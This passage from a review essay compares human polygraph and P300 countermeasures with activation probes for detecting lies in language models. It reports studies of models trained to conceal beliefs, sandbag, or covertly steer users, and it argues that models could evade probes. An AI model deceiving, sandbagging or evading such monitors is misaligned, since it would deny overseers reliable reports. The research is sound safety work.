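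The examiners' confidence rested partly on studies that could not have proved them wrong. Magiera reviewed 100 of his own deceptive cases in 1975 and reported that 90 percent of the people tested about a specific incident had purposely distorted their charts. He included no truthful cases, so he couldn't tell how often innocent people appear to do the same. Jayne claimed in 1981 that distortion was linked to deception, but he looked only at cases in which the examiner had already reported distortion. Honts and Hodes point out that his study therefore left out any countermeasures that examiners missed.

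A standard textbook by Reid and Inbau told examiners to treat attempts to distort the breathing or blood pressure tracing as a sign of deception. This is risky for innocent people, who may control their breathing because they are nervous. Examiners who can't recognise real countermeasures may also see countermeasures where there are none.

Motion sensors help examiners detect physical countermeasures. They are usually strain gauges in or under the chair that record small shifts in weight as an extra line on the chart. Ogilvie and Dutton (2008), in *Improving the Detection of Physical Countermeasures With Chair Sensors*, reanalysed unpublished data and found that examiners detected these countermeasures significantly better with the sensors. The sensors didn't change examiners' ratings of people who had not been told to use countermeasures, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from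 suspecting everyone more.

A chair sensor can't detect somebody counting backward by sevens. The only trace of such a mental countermeasure on the chart may be a stronger reaction to the comparison questions, which innocent people are also supposed to show. Brain scans also show fewer signs of a purely mental countermeasure, because it involves no planned movement that would activate the motor cortex.

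### The Complex Trial Protocol

P300 researchers instead tried to make the test itself harder to beat. The older P300 test gives the suspect two tasks at once. When "ring" appears, he has to decide whether it is the target word that requires the "yes" button. The test also depends on him noticing that a ring is what he stole, although nobody asks him to. Earlier research had shown that an unrelated second task takes attention away from rare items and shrinks the P300 they produce. Rosenfeld, Labkovsky and colleagues (2008), in *The Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)*, therefore moved the decision about the target to a later point. Each trial has four steps:

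1. A word appears in white for 0.3 seconds. It is either the critical item or one of four irrelevant items.
2. The suspect presses a button to show that he has seen it. The button is the same for every word, so he has nothing to decide.
3. The screen stays dark for between 1.1 and 1.55 seconds.
4. The word returns in colour. The suspect presses one button if it is green and another if it is any other colour.

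Only the brain wave that follows the white word counts towards the verdict. The colour task keeps the suspect watching the screen, but it no longer competes with recognition of the ring. To stop people from blurring their vision, the examiner interrupts every 20 to 30 trials and asks what the last word was. Anyone who gets this wrong more than once fails the test. Later versions replace the coloured word with a string of digits, such as 11111 for the target.

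Twelve students from an advanced laboratory class were the first to try to beat the protocol. The critical items were facts about themselves, such as their mother's first name. The students followed the three-week schedule of the 2004 experiment and used similar secret acts only in the second week. To help them, the researchers told them the irrelevant words several days ahead, had them learn which act belonged to which word, and explained why the method should work.

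The test flagged 11 of the 12 in the first and third weeks and 10 of the 12 in the second. The paper's summary reports hit rates above 90 percent, but the second week reaches that only if the P300 of one student with unusual brain waves is measured in a different time window. In a second experiment, 12 people from the Chicago area learned the countermeasure just before the test, and the test flagged at least 11 of them while they were using it.

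The false alarm rate was 0 or 8 percent, depending on the criterion, which is none or one of 12 innocent people. Both experiments used the same 12 people as the comparison group. One false alarm in 12 is compatible with a true rate as high as 38 percent.

As intended, the countermeasure enlarged the P300 to the irrelevant items. But the P300 to the critical item also grew, from an average of 11.3 to 13.8 microvolts across the two experiments, whereas in 2004 it had shrunk. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the countermeasure draws attention to the critical item. Before performing a secret act, a person has to check whether the word on the screen needs one, which means paying closer attention to the distinction that the test measures.

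### The word without a secret act

A reviewer of the 2008 paper suggested another reason the critical item had become easier to detect. The students performed a secret act for all four irrelevant words, so the critical item could have stood out even more as the only word that required none. *The P300-Based, Complex Trial Protocol for Concealed Information Detection* (Labkovsky and Rosenfeld, 2011) reports that Meixner and Rosenfeld confirmed this in 2010 and suggested that a suspect would do better to perform secret acts for only some of the irrelevant items.

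The students who beat the older test in 2004 had done exactly that, so the 2008 experiments tested the new protocol against what was probably a weaker version of the countermeasure.

Labkovsky and Rosenfeld filled this gap by varying the number of dates to which students made a secret response. Five groups of 12 students tried to hide their birth date, which was shown among four irrelevant dates. Depending on the group, they silently thought of a name, such as their own or a parent's, when they saw one, two, three or four of the irrelevant dates, or all five dates. The test flagged 57 of the 60 students, including at least 11 in every group. It also flagged all 13 guilty students who used no countermeasure and 1 of 13 innocent students.

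The results also fit the reviewer's explanation. The P300s to the birth date and to the irrelevant dates differed about as much in the group that used countermeasures on all four irrelevant dates as in the group that used none, and they differed less in the other four groups. Using countermeasures on every item except the critical one therefore seems to help the examiner, but the protocol didn't depend on suspects making that mistake.

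### Slower reactions

The protocol can also show that somebody is using a countermeasure, because secret acts delay the button press, as they did in 2004. In the first 2008 experiment, all 12 students reacted significantly more slowly in the second week than in the first. The one student who had clearly beaten the P300 measure was 59 milliseconds slower, so the researchers could say that the test had caught everyone, either by the P300 or by reaction time.

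But three of the 12 students had reaction times in the second week that were within the normal range for the first. (The P300 test flagged all three.) The police also don't have recordings from a week when the suspect wasn't using a countermeasure, so an examiner has to compare the suspect with other people, or compare the suspect's reactions to different words in the same session. In these experiments, people without a countermeasure tended to react most slowly to the critical item, and people with one reacted more slowly to the irrelevant items.

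Labkovsky and Rosenfeld tried a reaction-time cut-off based on innocent people, who took an average of 479 milliseconds to respond to the irrelevant dates. They classified anyone slower than 662 milliseconds as using a countermeasure. This identified 41 of the 60 students who used one, but also wrongly identified 1 of 11 innocent students and 1 of 12 guilty students who used none. Raising the cut-off to 761 milliseconds reduced the number of correct identifications to 28 and still wrongly identified one innocent student.

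Rosenfeld's laboratory then found a way to defeat its own use of reaction times to detect countermeasures. In the earlier experiments, the researchers had told people to perform the secret act before pressing the button. Sokolovsky, Rothenberg and colleagues (2011), in *A novel countermeasure against the reaction time index of countermeasure use*, told 13 people to do both at the same time. Their reaction times were indistinguishable from those of guilty people who used no countermeasure. The P300 test still detected 11 of the 13.

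Sokolovsky and colleagues admit that neither they nor the reviewers of their recent studies had thought of this. The 2008 paper discussed a different way to hide slow reactions, in which the suspect deliberately delays the response to the critical item as well. It predicted that this would backfire, because the extra task would make the critical item more meaningful and enlarge its P300.

In response, the laboratory made the countermeasure harder to carry out by using eight irrelevant items instead of four. Researchers could again tell from reaction times who was using a countermeasure, even when people performed the act and pressed the button at the same time. Labkovsky and Rosenfeld cite an experiment by Hu, Hegeman and others for this result. The P300 also remained accurate in that experiment.

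### A possible brain wave for countermeasures

Some countermeasure users also produced an unexpected positive wave about 900 milliseconds after the critical item, at electrodes on the front and top of the head. Rosenfeld and Labkovsky first reported this wave, which they called the P900, in 2010. It appeared when people made a secret response to two of the four irrelevant items, but not in innocent people or in guilty people who used no countermeasure.

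They suggested that the P900 occurs when a person realises that a word needs no further response. Someone who has secret responses for "watch" and "necklace" has to check every word, and can relax when the word is "ring". *P900* (2013) explored the same hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the P900 reflects sorting words into those that need a response and those that don't, and an innocent person who sorted them the same way might produce it too.

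In the experiment with five countermeasure groups, the P900 was clear when people covered two or three of the four irrelevant dates, but not when they covered one, all four, or all five dates. Labkovsky and Rosenfeld argue that its absence matters little because the P300 to the birth date was more prominent in the groups without a P900. Only the 12 people who covered three dates provided new evidence of the wave, because the data for the group that covered two dates came from the 2010 study. The paper compares group averages and doesn't report how many individuals the P900 could identify.

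### Tests by other laboratories

By 2016, researchers had published more than a dozen studies of the Complex Trial Protocol, none independent of its developers. In *The first independent study on the Complex Trial Protocol*, Lukács, Weiss and colleagues (2016) tested 60 people in Hungary, 46 of whom tried to hide their family name among six others. They found that the protocol's resistance to countermeasures depends on what the examiner compares the critical item with.

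Most studies compare the P300 produced by the critical item with the average for all the irrelevant items. The 2008 paper also introduced a stricter test, which compares it with the largest P300 produced by any irrelevant item. This protects innocent people better, because a critical item that is slightly above average by chance will rarely exceed the largest of the others. But it also makes the test easier for a guilty person to defeat. Suppose that "ring" produces a response of 10, two of the six irrelevant items also produce 10 because of a countermeasure, and the other four produce 2. The response to "ring" is well above the irrelevant items' average of about 4.7, but no larger than the highest irrelevant response.

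A hint of this problem had appeared in the first experiment of 2008. The strict comparison flagged only 8 of the 12 students in the week they used the countermeasure, but 11 in each of the other weeks. Taking reaction times into account raised the count for the countermeasure week to 10.

Lukács and colleagues had two groups use countermeasures. One group silently said their father's name at one irrelevant name and their mother's at another. The other group used a simpler method, with one neutral word for two of the irrelevant names and a second word for everything else, including their own name. The table shows how many people in each group the test flagged at 90 percent confidence, and the AUROC for telling guilty people from innocent ones:

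| Group | Flagged, compared with average | Flagged, compared with largest | AUROC, average | AUROC, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| Guilty, no countermeasure | 14 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Guilty, parents' names | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Guilty, two neutral words | 12 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The comparison with the average still worked well against both methods. With the strict comparison, the drop from 0.98 to 0.78 was statistically significant, but the difference between the two countermeasures was not, so it isn't clear that the simpler method works better. Reaction times would have been of limited use, since neither countermeasure group was slower overall than the innocent group. But countermeasure users did respond more slowly to the two names they had singled out than to the other irrelevant names.

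Lukács and colleagues recommend basing the verdict on the average and using the strict comparison only as extra support for a guilty verdict. That advice doesn't help if the police don't know the critical item. Meixner and Rosenfeld had proposed using the protocol in such cases, for example to identify which of several cities a terrorist group plans to attack by finding the one that produces the largest P300. In the Hungarian experiment, 13 of the 31 countermeasure users (42 percent) had a larger response to an irrelevant name than to their own, so this method would have picked the wrong name. This happened with only 1 of the 15 guilty people who used no countermeasure.

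In a second independent study, *An independent validation of the EEG-based Complex Trial Protocol* (2021), the test correctly classified all 14 innocent students, 15 of 16 guilty ones, and 14 of 15 guilty students who counted backward throughout. The students who counted made more mistakes with the buttons and with the questions about the last word than either of the other groups, but their reaction times differed only from those of the innocent students. Counting backward had already been largely ineffective against the older P300 test, so the result is little evidence of whether the protocol can withstand better countermeasures.

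### What the resistance covers

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the critical item was a fact about the person's own life, such as a family name or birth date. These facts are far more familiar than an object somebody saw once in a drawer, and P300 tests are generally better at detecting them than at detecting details of a crime. Rosenfeld and four colleagues acknowledged in a 2013 review that the protocol's accuracy had fallen to about 75 percent in some mock-crime studies. A high hit rate for people hiding their own surname therefore doesn't show how well the protocol would resist a thief's countermeasures.

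The studies also don't show how the protocol treats innocent people who use countermeasures, because their innocent participants were never told to use any. Sokolovsky and colleagues write that trying to beat the test is probably further evidence of guilt. To support that, researchers would need to know how often innocent suspects try to beat it too.

Rosenfeld's laboratory designed the protocol to resist the secret acts that had beaten the older test, and it mostly has. Other strategies exposed different weaknesses. Performing the act while pressing the button hid the slow reactions, and singling out two irrelevant items undermined the strict comparison. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, memory suppression worked against the P300 alone but not against the measure that includes the dip that follows it.

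The full title of Labkovsky and Rosenfeld's paper describes the protocol as resistant to "any number of sequential countermeasures against up to five irrelevant stimuli". "Sequential" means the suspect performs the secret act before pressing the button. Labkovsky and Rosenfeld tested that strategy thoroughly, but only with birth dates and only by comparing the critical item with the average.

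## How well activation probes detect lying in models

When an activation probe misses a lie, the model may have evaded the probe, or the probe may be bad at detecting that kind of lie. Human lie detection has the same ambiguity. Mertens's brain-wave test missed more than half of the guilty students who did nothing to evade it, and anyone who saw only those students' results could have wrongly concluded that they had used a countermeasure.

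A lie can get a low probe score because the model acted to lower the score or because the probe would have missed the lie anyway. A model has evaded a probe if the probe catches its lies less often when the model acts to lower the score than when it doesn't. To make this comparison, researchers first need to know how well probes detect lies that models aren't trying to hide from them.

### The Apollo probe

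In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built the best-known deception probe. They trained it on simple facts paired with honest or deceptive instructions, then tested it on the model's own replies in more realistic scenarios. The scenarios included the insider trading case, role-plays in which a character has a reason to deceive somebody, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability.

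According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in scenarios such as insider trading and sandbagging. The Apollo researchers also set a threshold that only 1 percent of ordinary chat replies were supposed to exceed, and reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at that threshold.

That hit rate was probably too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code did not match the published method. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should also be based on those averages. The code pooled the tokens of all the ordinary replies and used the score that 1 percent of tokens exceeded. With a threshold based on whole replies, the hit rate in the role-play scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. This drop means that the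 corrected threshold was higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary replies. The error doesn't affect the AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the hit rate.

### Lying on instruction

Most early evidence came from Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model, or weaker models. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). They asked each model trivia questions it could answer correctly, once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or a direct instruction.

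Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84, and it ranged from 0.64 on a small Qwen model to 0.95 on several larger ones. If the false alarm rate on these questions was 1 percent, as intended, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 means the probe flagged about 69 percent of lies.

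Cooney and colleagues also trained their own probe, called Did-You-Lie. After the model's reply, they ask whether it lied in its last message, let it answer yes or no, and read the activations at that answer. This probe's median was 0.82.

Lies by more capable models were generally easier to detect. The rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71 for the four detectors in the study, two of which don't use activations. This is some evidence against the worry that lies become harder to detect as models improve, but the trend has exceptions. On Kimi K2.6, the most capable of the 31 models, the Apollo probe scored only 0.84 and Did-You-Lie 0.73.

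### Different kinds of deception

How well a probe works depends at least as much on the type of lie as on the model. Natarajan and colleagues tested the Apollo recipe on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, using ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 for a game in which the prompt openly told the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than guessing, for questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it could otherwise state correctly.

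One false alarm suggests why. The model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. Asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, it told the truth, and the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe classifies a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Such a probe would also fail to flag a spokesperson who lied as instructed.

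The researchers then trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the facts for only 2.5 percent. Probes trained on instructions about a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, did better than the general probe. Picking the best of these for each set of replies raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but this overstates their performance because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. A single probe chosen beforehand averaged 0.721.

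In a fairer test, Natarajan and colleagues generated new examples of 16 kinds of deception and tested each kind with the probe meant for it. That probe beat the general one on 12 of the 16 kinds, but it was among the best three probes on only 8. They conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build probes for those. The drawback is that developers have to anticipate the kind of deception a model will use.

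### How researchers establish what a model believes

A model's false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. An experimenter who sends a volunteer to steal a ring can be confident that the volunteer knows about the theft, but nobody has such direct knowledge of what a model believes.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe several ways researchers can mistake a model's false statement for a lie. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model playing a liar may only be following instructions in a piece of fiction. And a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, in which case its false answer is sincere.

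Researchers have three main ways to show that a model believes otherwise than it says, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set out:

- The conversation itself contains the truth. For example, a tool has just told the model that a test failed, and the model reports that it passed.
- The model gives the true answer when it has no reason to lie. In one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, and then used a misleading hint to make it switch.
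- The model's training required the belief. Someone who has trained a model to pursue a secret goal has a reason to think that it knows about the goal.

The most common way to find out what a model believes is to ask it a neutral question, but this method is error-prone. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. They also tested whether models stuck to the false answer when challenged. When another AI model reviewed the cases with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. Many models that had seemed to give in to a user's opinion had probably varied their answers at random. Cooney and colleagues had a model check an older dataset, and it disagreed with 34 percent of the "lie" labels and 13 percent of the "honest" labels, so even a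 perfect lie detector would get a mediocre score on data like this.

To study secrets that come from training, Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers counted a denial as a lie only if this reasoning clearly showed the belief. Because they had also trained the model on such reasoning, they checked whether the belief affected other tasks. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model used the feminine "allée". On new questions where gender mattered, the newer of their two base models acted on the trained belief 78 percent of the time and the older one 60 percent.

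Cooney and colleagues admit that the method is partly circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must already have some way to tell what it believes, so their tests leave out any lie that no existing method can reveal.

### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues used this method to build 13 models with hidden behaviours. Some concealed what they assumed about the user's gender, some invented academic citations, and some did badly on maths questions asked in English. All 13 denied their behaviour when asked. The table compares the detectors' median results on these models with their results when a prompt told the original models to lie. The third detector looks for a pattern in how likely the model is to answer yes or no to 50 unrelated questions.

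| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC fell only to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold taken from ordinary chat no longer separated the two. Mertens's correlation method had a similar problem with students who used secret acts. An AI model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

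Cooney and colleagues ran a control that helps explain this drop. They took a model without this training and instructed it to assume a gender and deny it. The Apollo probe did no better on this model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so its failure came from the kind of lie and not from the training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training did weaken the signal it uses. But nobody had trained the models to evade a probe, so any weakening was a side effect and not a countermeasure.

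### What a probe may have learned instead

In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may be detecting the template rather than lying in general.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed tests to expose such shortcuts. They had three models answer factual questions as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and 13 other characters who reject established facts. The same models also answered the questions correctly as ordinary assistants. Many existing probes separated the two sets of answers well. However, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by noticing the instruction. The researchers therefore inserted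 the true answers after the character instructions as well.

In another test, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then gave the model either the correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Only false answers follow a character instruction | Both follow it | Wrong answer obeys the format |
|---|---|---|---|
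| Apollo | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the brackets test, both older probes usually rated the wrong answer that followed instructions as more honest than the right answer that disobeyed them. To a large extent, the probes had learned to detect disobedience. This also fits the false alarm about Boeing, where the truthful answer went against the model's role.

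von Klinski and colleagues avoided the problem by adding training examples in which the instructions demand a false answer. Their probe's perfect score in the brackets test is unsurprising, since they had designed the training for such cases, but the result with the characters is more impressive. They also count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is openly playing a part. Smith and colleagues would question whether that is lying at all. And not every shortcut has a name yet. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed the brackets test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when all the answers followed a character instruction.

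A probe can miss lies even when the model's activations contain signs of them. Yoo and Skapars (2026) found this with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. A probe trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.706 on false insider trading reports, 0.874 on a related insider trading test and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each of these scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the role-play probe was weighting the wrong parts of the information in the activations.

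Yoo and Skapars then broke the activations down into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They looked for a small group of components that would let a probe trained only on role-play detect other kinds of deception. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to about 0.93 for the insider trading reports and 0.83 for sandbagging. Finding these components required labelled examples of the new deception, which a developer wouldn't have. When an AI model instead picked components by judging descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the AUROC rose to 0.881 for insider trading but only to 0.662 for sandbagging.

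Other kinds of detectors have the same problem. Hopkins and colleagues retrained whole models to report whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The classifier that could detect whether people recognised a face only when they were thinking about recognition failed in a similar way, and those people weren't trying to hide anything either.

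### Deception without a false statement

Some deceptive answers contain no lie. For example, a model asked what industry the chip maker Broadcom works in could reply that Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) offered three small models a choice between honest, false and misleading answers to 97 questions. After seeing two examples of how to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B 67 times and Mistral 7B 22 times.

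Berger also trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and ran them on all the answers. On Gemma, the probe flagged 83.5 percent of the lies, 47.4 percent of the misleading answers and 17.5 percent of the honest ones. Probes trained on statements within a short dialogue detected misleading answers better. On Gemma, this kind of probe flagged 80.4 percent of the lies, 63.9 percent of the misleading answers and 5.2 percent of the honest ones. On Mistral, it flagged more misleading answers than lies.

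Saying something true but misleading would be a countermeasure if a model did it to get past a probe. Berger's models did it because the prompt asked them to, so the lower detection rate reflects what the probes had learned to detect.

### Larger probes and more data

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tried to overcome these weaknesses with far more training data. They assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Their most complex probe is a small neural network that reads activations from six layers at every token of the last exchange, whereas the Apollo probe reads only one layer.

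The researchers also changed how the probe produces its score. After a reply, they ask the model whether it was truthful, fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and subtract one score from the other. Anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out. Polygraph examiners also compare two responses from the same session, but here the researchers write both answers.

Researchers tested activation probes on AI agents that had a normal computer task and instructions to carry out a second, secret task. The best probe distinguished the steps that served the secret task from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.987. The strongest language model that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and cost far more to run. The results were still improving with more training data when the researchers ran out of it.

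Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested their probe on seven of the hidden behaviours that Cooney and colleagues had trained into models, plus an eighth. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two in which the model concealed the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues also used an older base model, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with their median of 0.75, but much of the earlier failure clearly came from the probes. The probe's extra complexity may not be necessary for this task, since simply comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question about truthfulness gave a median of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

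The AUROC was lowest, at 0.63, for the model that deliberately did badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model often lacks knowledge of its habit. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

Results from the eighth model support the same conclusion. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with free users. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest answers, the probe caught 94 percent of the denials to business customers but only 2 percent of those to free users. The model worded its denials similarly in both cases. With free users, it may not have represented itself as having the goal, in which case there was no lie to detect. Developers who test such a model only as free users will not learn how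 it treats business customers, even though it isn't evading detection.

### Probes in use

At least one developer uses activation probes in a public product, to detect misuse rather than lying. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public versions of Gemini, Google's main language model. These probes use Gemini's activations while it processes a user's message to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Anthropic have also studied probes for detecting misuse.

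Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run, since the model has to compute the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that checks every message. The most accurate arrangement used the probe for the clear cases and a language model for the uncertain 8 percent. The probes were weakest on unfamiliar input, especially very long messages. They also did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

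In this setting, the user has a reason to evade the probe, but the model whose activations it reads isn't trying to hide anything. Success at catching misuse is therefore weak evidence that a probe would catch a model that lies. Kramár and colleagues studied only what users write, and left probes for the model's own output to future work.

Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend that developers monitor any potentially risky model with such probes, but warn that false alarms could be a problem. They set most of their thresholds so that the probe flags 1 percent of innocent steps. At that rate, an honest agent that takes 200 steps would set off about two false alarms.

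## The argument from people to models, premise by premise

None of the human experiments involved a language model, so applying their results to activation probes takes an argument:

1. A lie detector reads a correlate of deception, meaning something that tends to accompany a lie.
2. A subject who can change that correlate at the right moments can defeat the detector.
3. People learned to do this with modest coaching.
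4. Models have the knowledge, control and practice that those people had, or can get them.
5. So a probe's accuracy on models that aren't trying to evade it overstates its accuracy on models that are.

The conclusion doesn't strictly need premise 3. The human results show that changing the signal is possible in practice, and they suggest how much help it takes. The conclusion doesn't imply that any model wants to evade a probe, and we can't infer from it how far accuracy would fall.

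### Premise 1: the detector reads a correlate

The premise that a liar can change the measured signal without changing the lie holds for the polygraph. Sweat plays no part in telling a lie, so a person who sweats less can lie just as well as before. But a model's activations are part of the computation that produces its lie. A good enough probe might therefore detect the deception itself, in which case the model couldn't change the signal without changing the lie.

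*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) gives this objection some support. Dingeto found a pattern in a model's activations that marks which of several answers the model recognises as correct, even when it gives a different one. Adding this pattern to the activations for a wrong answer made Gemma 2 9B choose that answer 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random patterns. The model evidently uses the pattern when it picks an answer, whereas making a suspect's fingers sweat wouldn't change what he says. But the added pattern failed about four times out of five, and Dingeto doesn't claim that the model needs it. The pattern also marks recognition of the correct answer, which occurs in honest models too.

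Most deception probes are further from detecting deception itself. In one test by von Klinski and colleagues, the prompt contained a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, along with several examples that followed the rule. This made a false answer more likely than a true one. The Apollo probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.40, which means it tended to rate the false answers as more honest. The Did-You-Lie probe scored perfectly on this test but failed the one with the square brackets. Every earlier probe failed at least one of three such tests on this model, while the researchers' redesigned probe passed all three. Premise 1 therefore holds for the older probes, but better training data may weaken it.

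Nobody knows whether this holds for strategic deception, the kind that developers fear most. Smith and colleagues adapt a ranking of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators through its shape alone, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to lie whenever it sees a certain phrase may be more like the opossum. A probe that catches such reflexes could miss strategic lies, or vice versa, and researchers have too few confidently labelled examples of strategic deception to find out.

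### Premise 2: changing the signal defeats the detector

Human examiners mostly compare a person's reactions with each other, but developers usually fix a probe's threshold beforehand. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), for example, researchers set the threshold using 10,000 samples of ordinary chat. A model can't change such a threshold through its behavior in a later conversation.

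That rules out the usual human method of reacting more strongly to the other questions, but it also removes a safeguard. A thief who dampens every reaction gets an inconclusive polygraph result, whereas a model whose scores all fell would pass without having to identify which questions mattered. Developers could restore some of this safeguard by regularly resetting the threshold based on the model's ordinary replies, because a general fall in scores would then lower the threshold too.

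Some detectors for models do make a comparison within the test. The FAR.AI probe compares the scores for "Yes" and "No" after a question about truthfulness. Dingeto's method, modelled on the concealed information test, compares the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. It uses questions the model can answer to learn how activations for right and wrong options differ, then scores each option in a new question. Suppose the four options score 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model chooses the second. The gap between the highest score and the chosen option's score is 0.5, which suggests that the model is hiding the answer. If it chooses the first option, the gap is zero.

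The method identified the hidden answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 across eight models prompted to answer wrongly. On questions the models couldn't answer, its balanced accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing. In three models trained to hide their knowledge, the gap distinguished hidden answers from ignorance with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89. A method like this uses irrelevant items, so the usual human countermeasure has at least a theoretical counterpart. Dingeto claims that the method works only on models not trained to evade it.

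The Did-You-Lie probe is less like an interrogation than it seems, because the follow-up question only provides a standard moment at which to read the activations, and there is no second response to compare with the first. Cooney and colleagues trained the probe on models that were honest, models that lied and then confessed, and models that lied and then denied it. The probe therefore couldn't rely on the word "no", which followed both honest answers and lies.

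Another objection to premise 2 is that a polygraph examiner scores only about four channels, while a probe can use thousands of activations at every word. However, a linear probe adds these activations into a single score, and many different sets of activations produce the same score, so a subject would only have to change the total. The human evidence doesn't show that richer recordings give much protection either, since a mental strategy also reduced the hit rate of a classifier that used activity from across the whole brain.

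Richer recordings are more useful if the examiner can go back to them. Developers can store a model's activations and train new probes on them later. Leaving no trace that any future probe could find is probably much harder than getting past one known probe.

Examiners can also watch a person's body for signs of a countermeasure. Slow reactions can reveal that the person is secretly using one, and a chair sensor can detect a tensed muscle. A model has no body to watch, but its developers can record every activation and any reasoning it writes out. This record is more complete than any polygraph examiner's, but developers need to know what evasion would look like in it.

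A probe doesn't have to use activations from the model under suspicion. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the work of agents based on Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that second model's activations. The probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. An agent could affect this probe only through what it writes and does. However, the probe has no access to anything the agent knows but doesn't reveal.

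### The case for reading internals

Some researchers think these differences make probes more promising than human lie detection. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026) says that a model could learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex. But a model that lies only when nobody will catch it, or that invents plausible excuses, has to keep its story consistent in many situations. The team argues that such a model probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth and of the fact that it is deceiving someone, and that a probe could read that representation.

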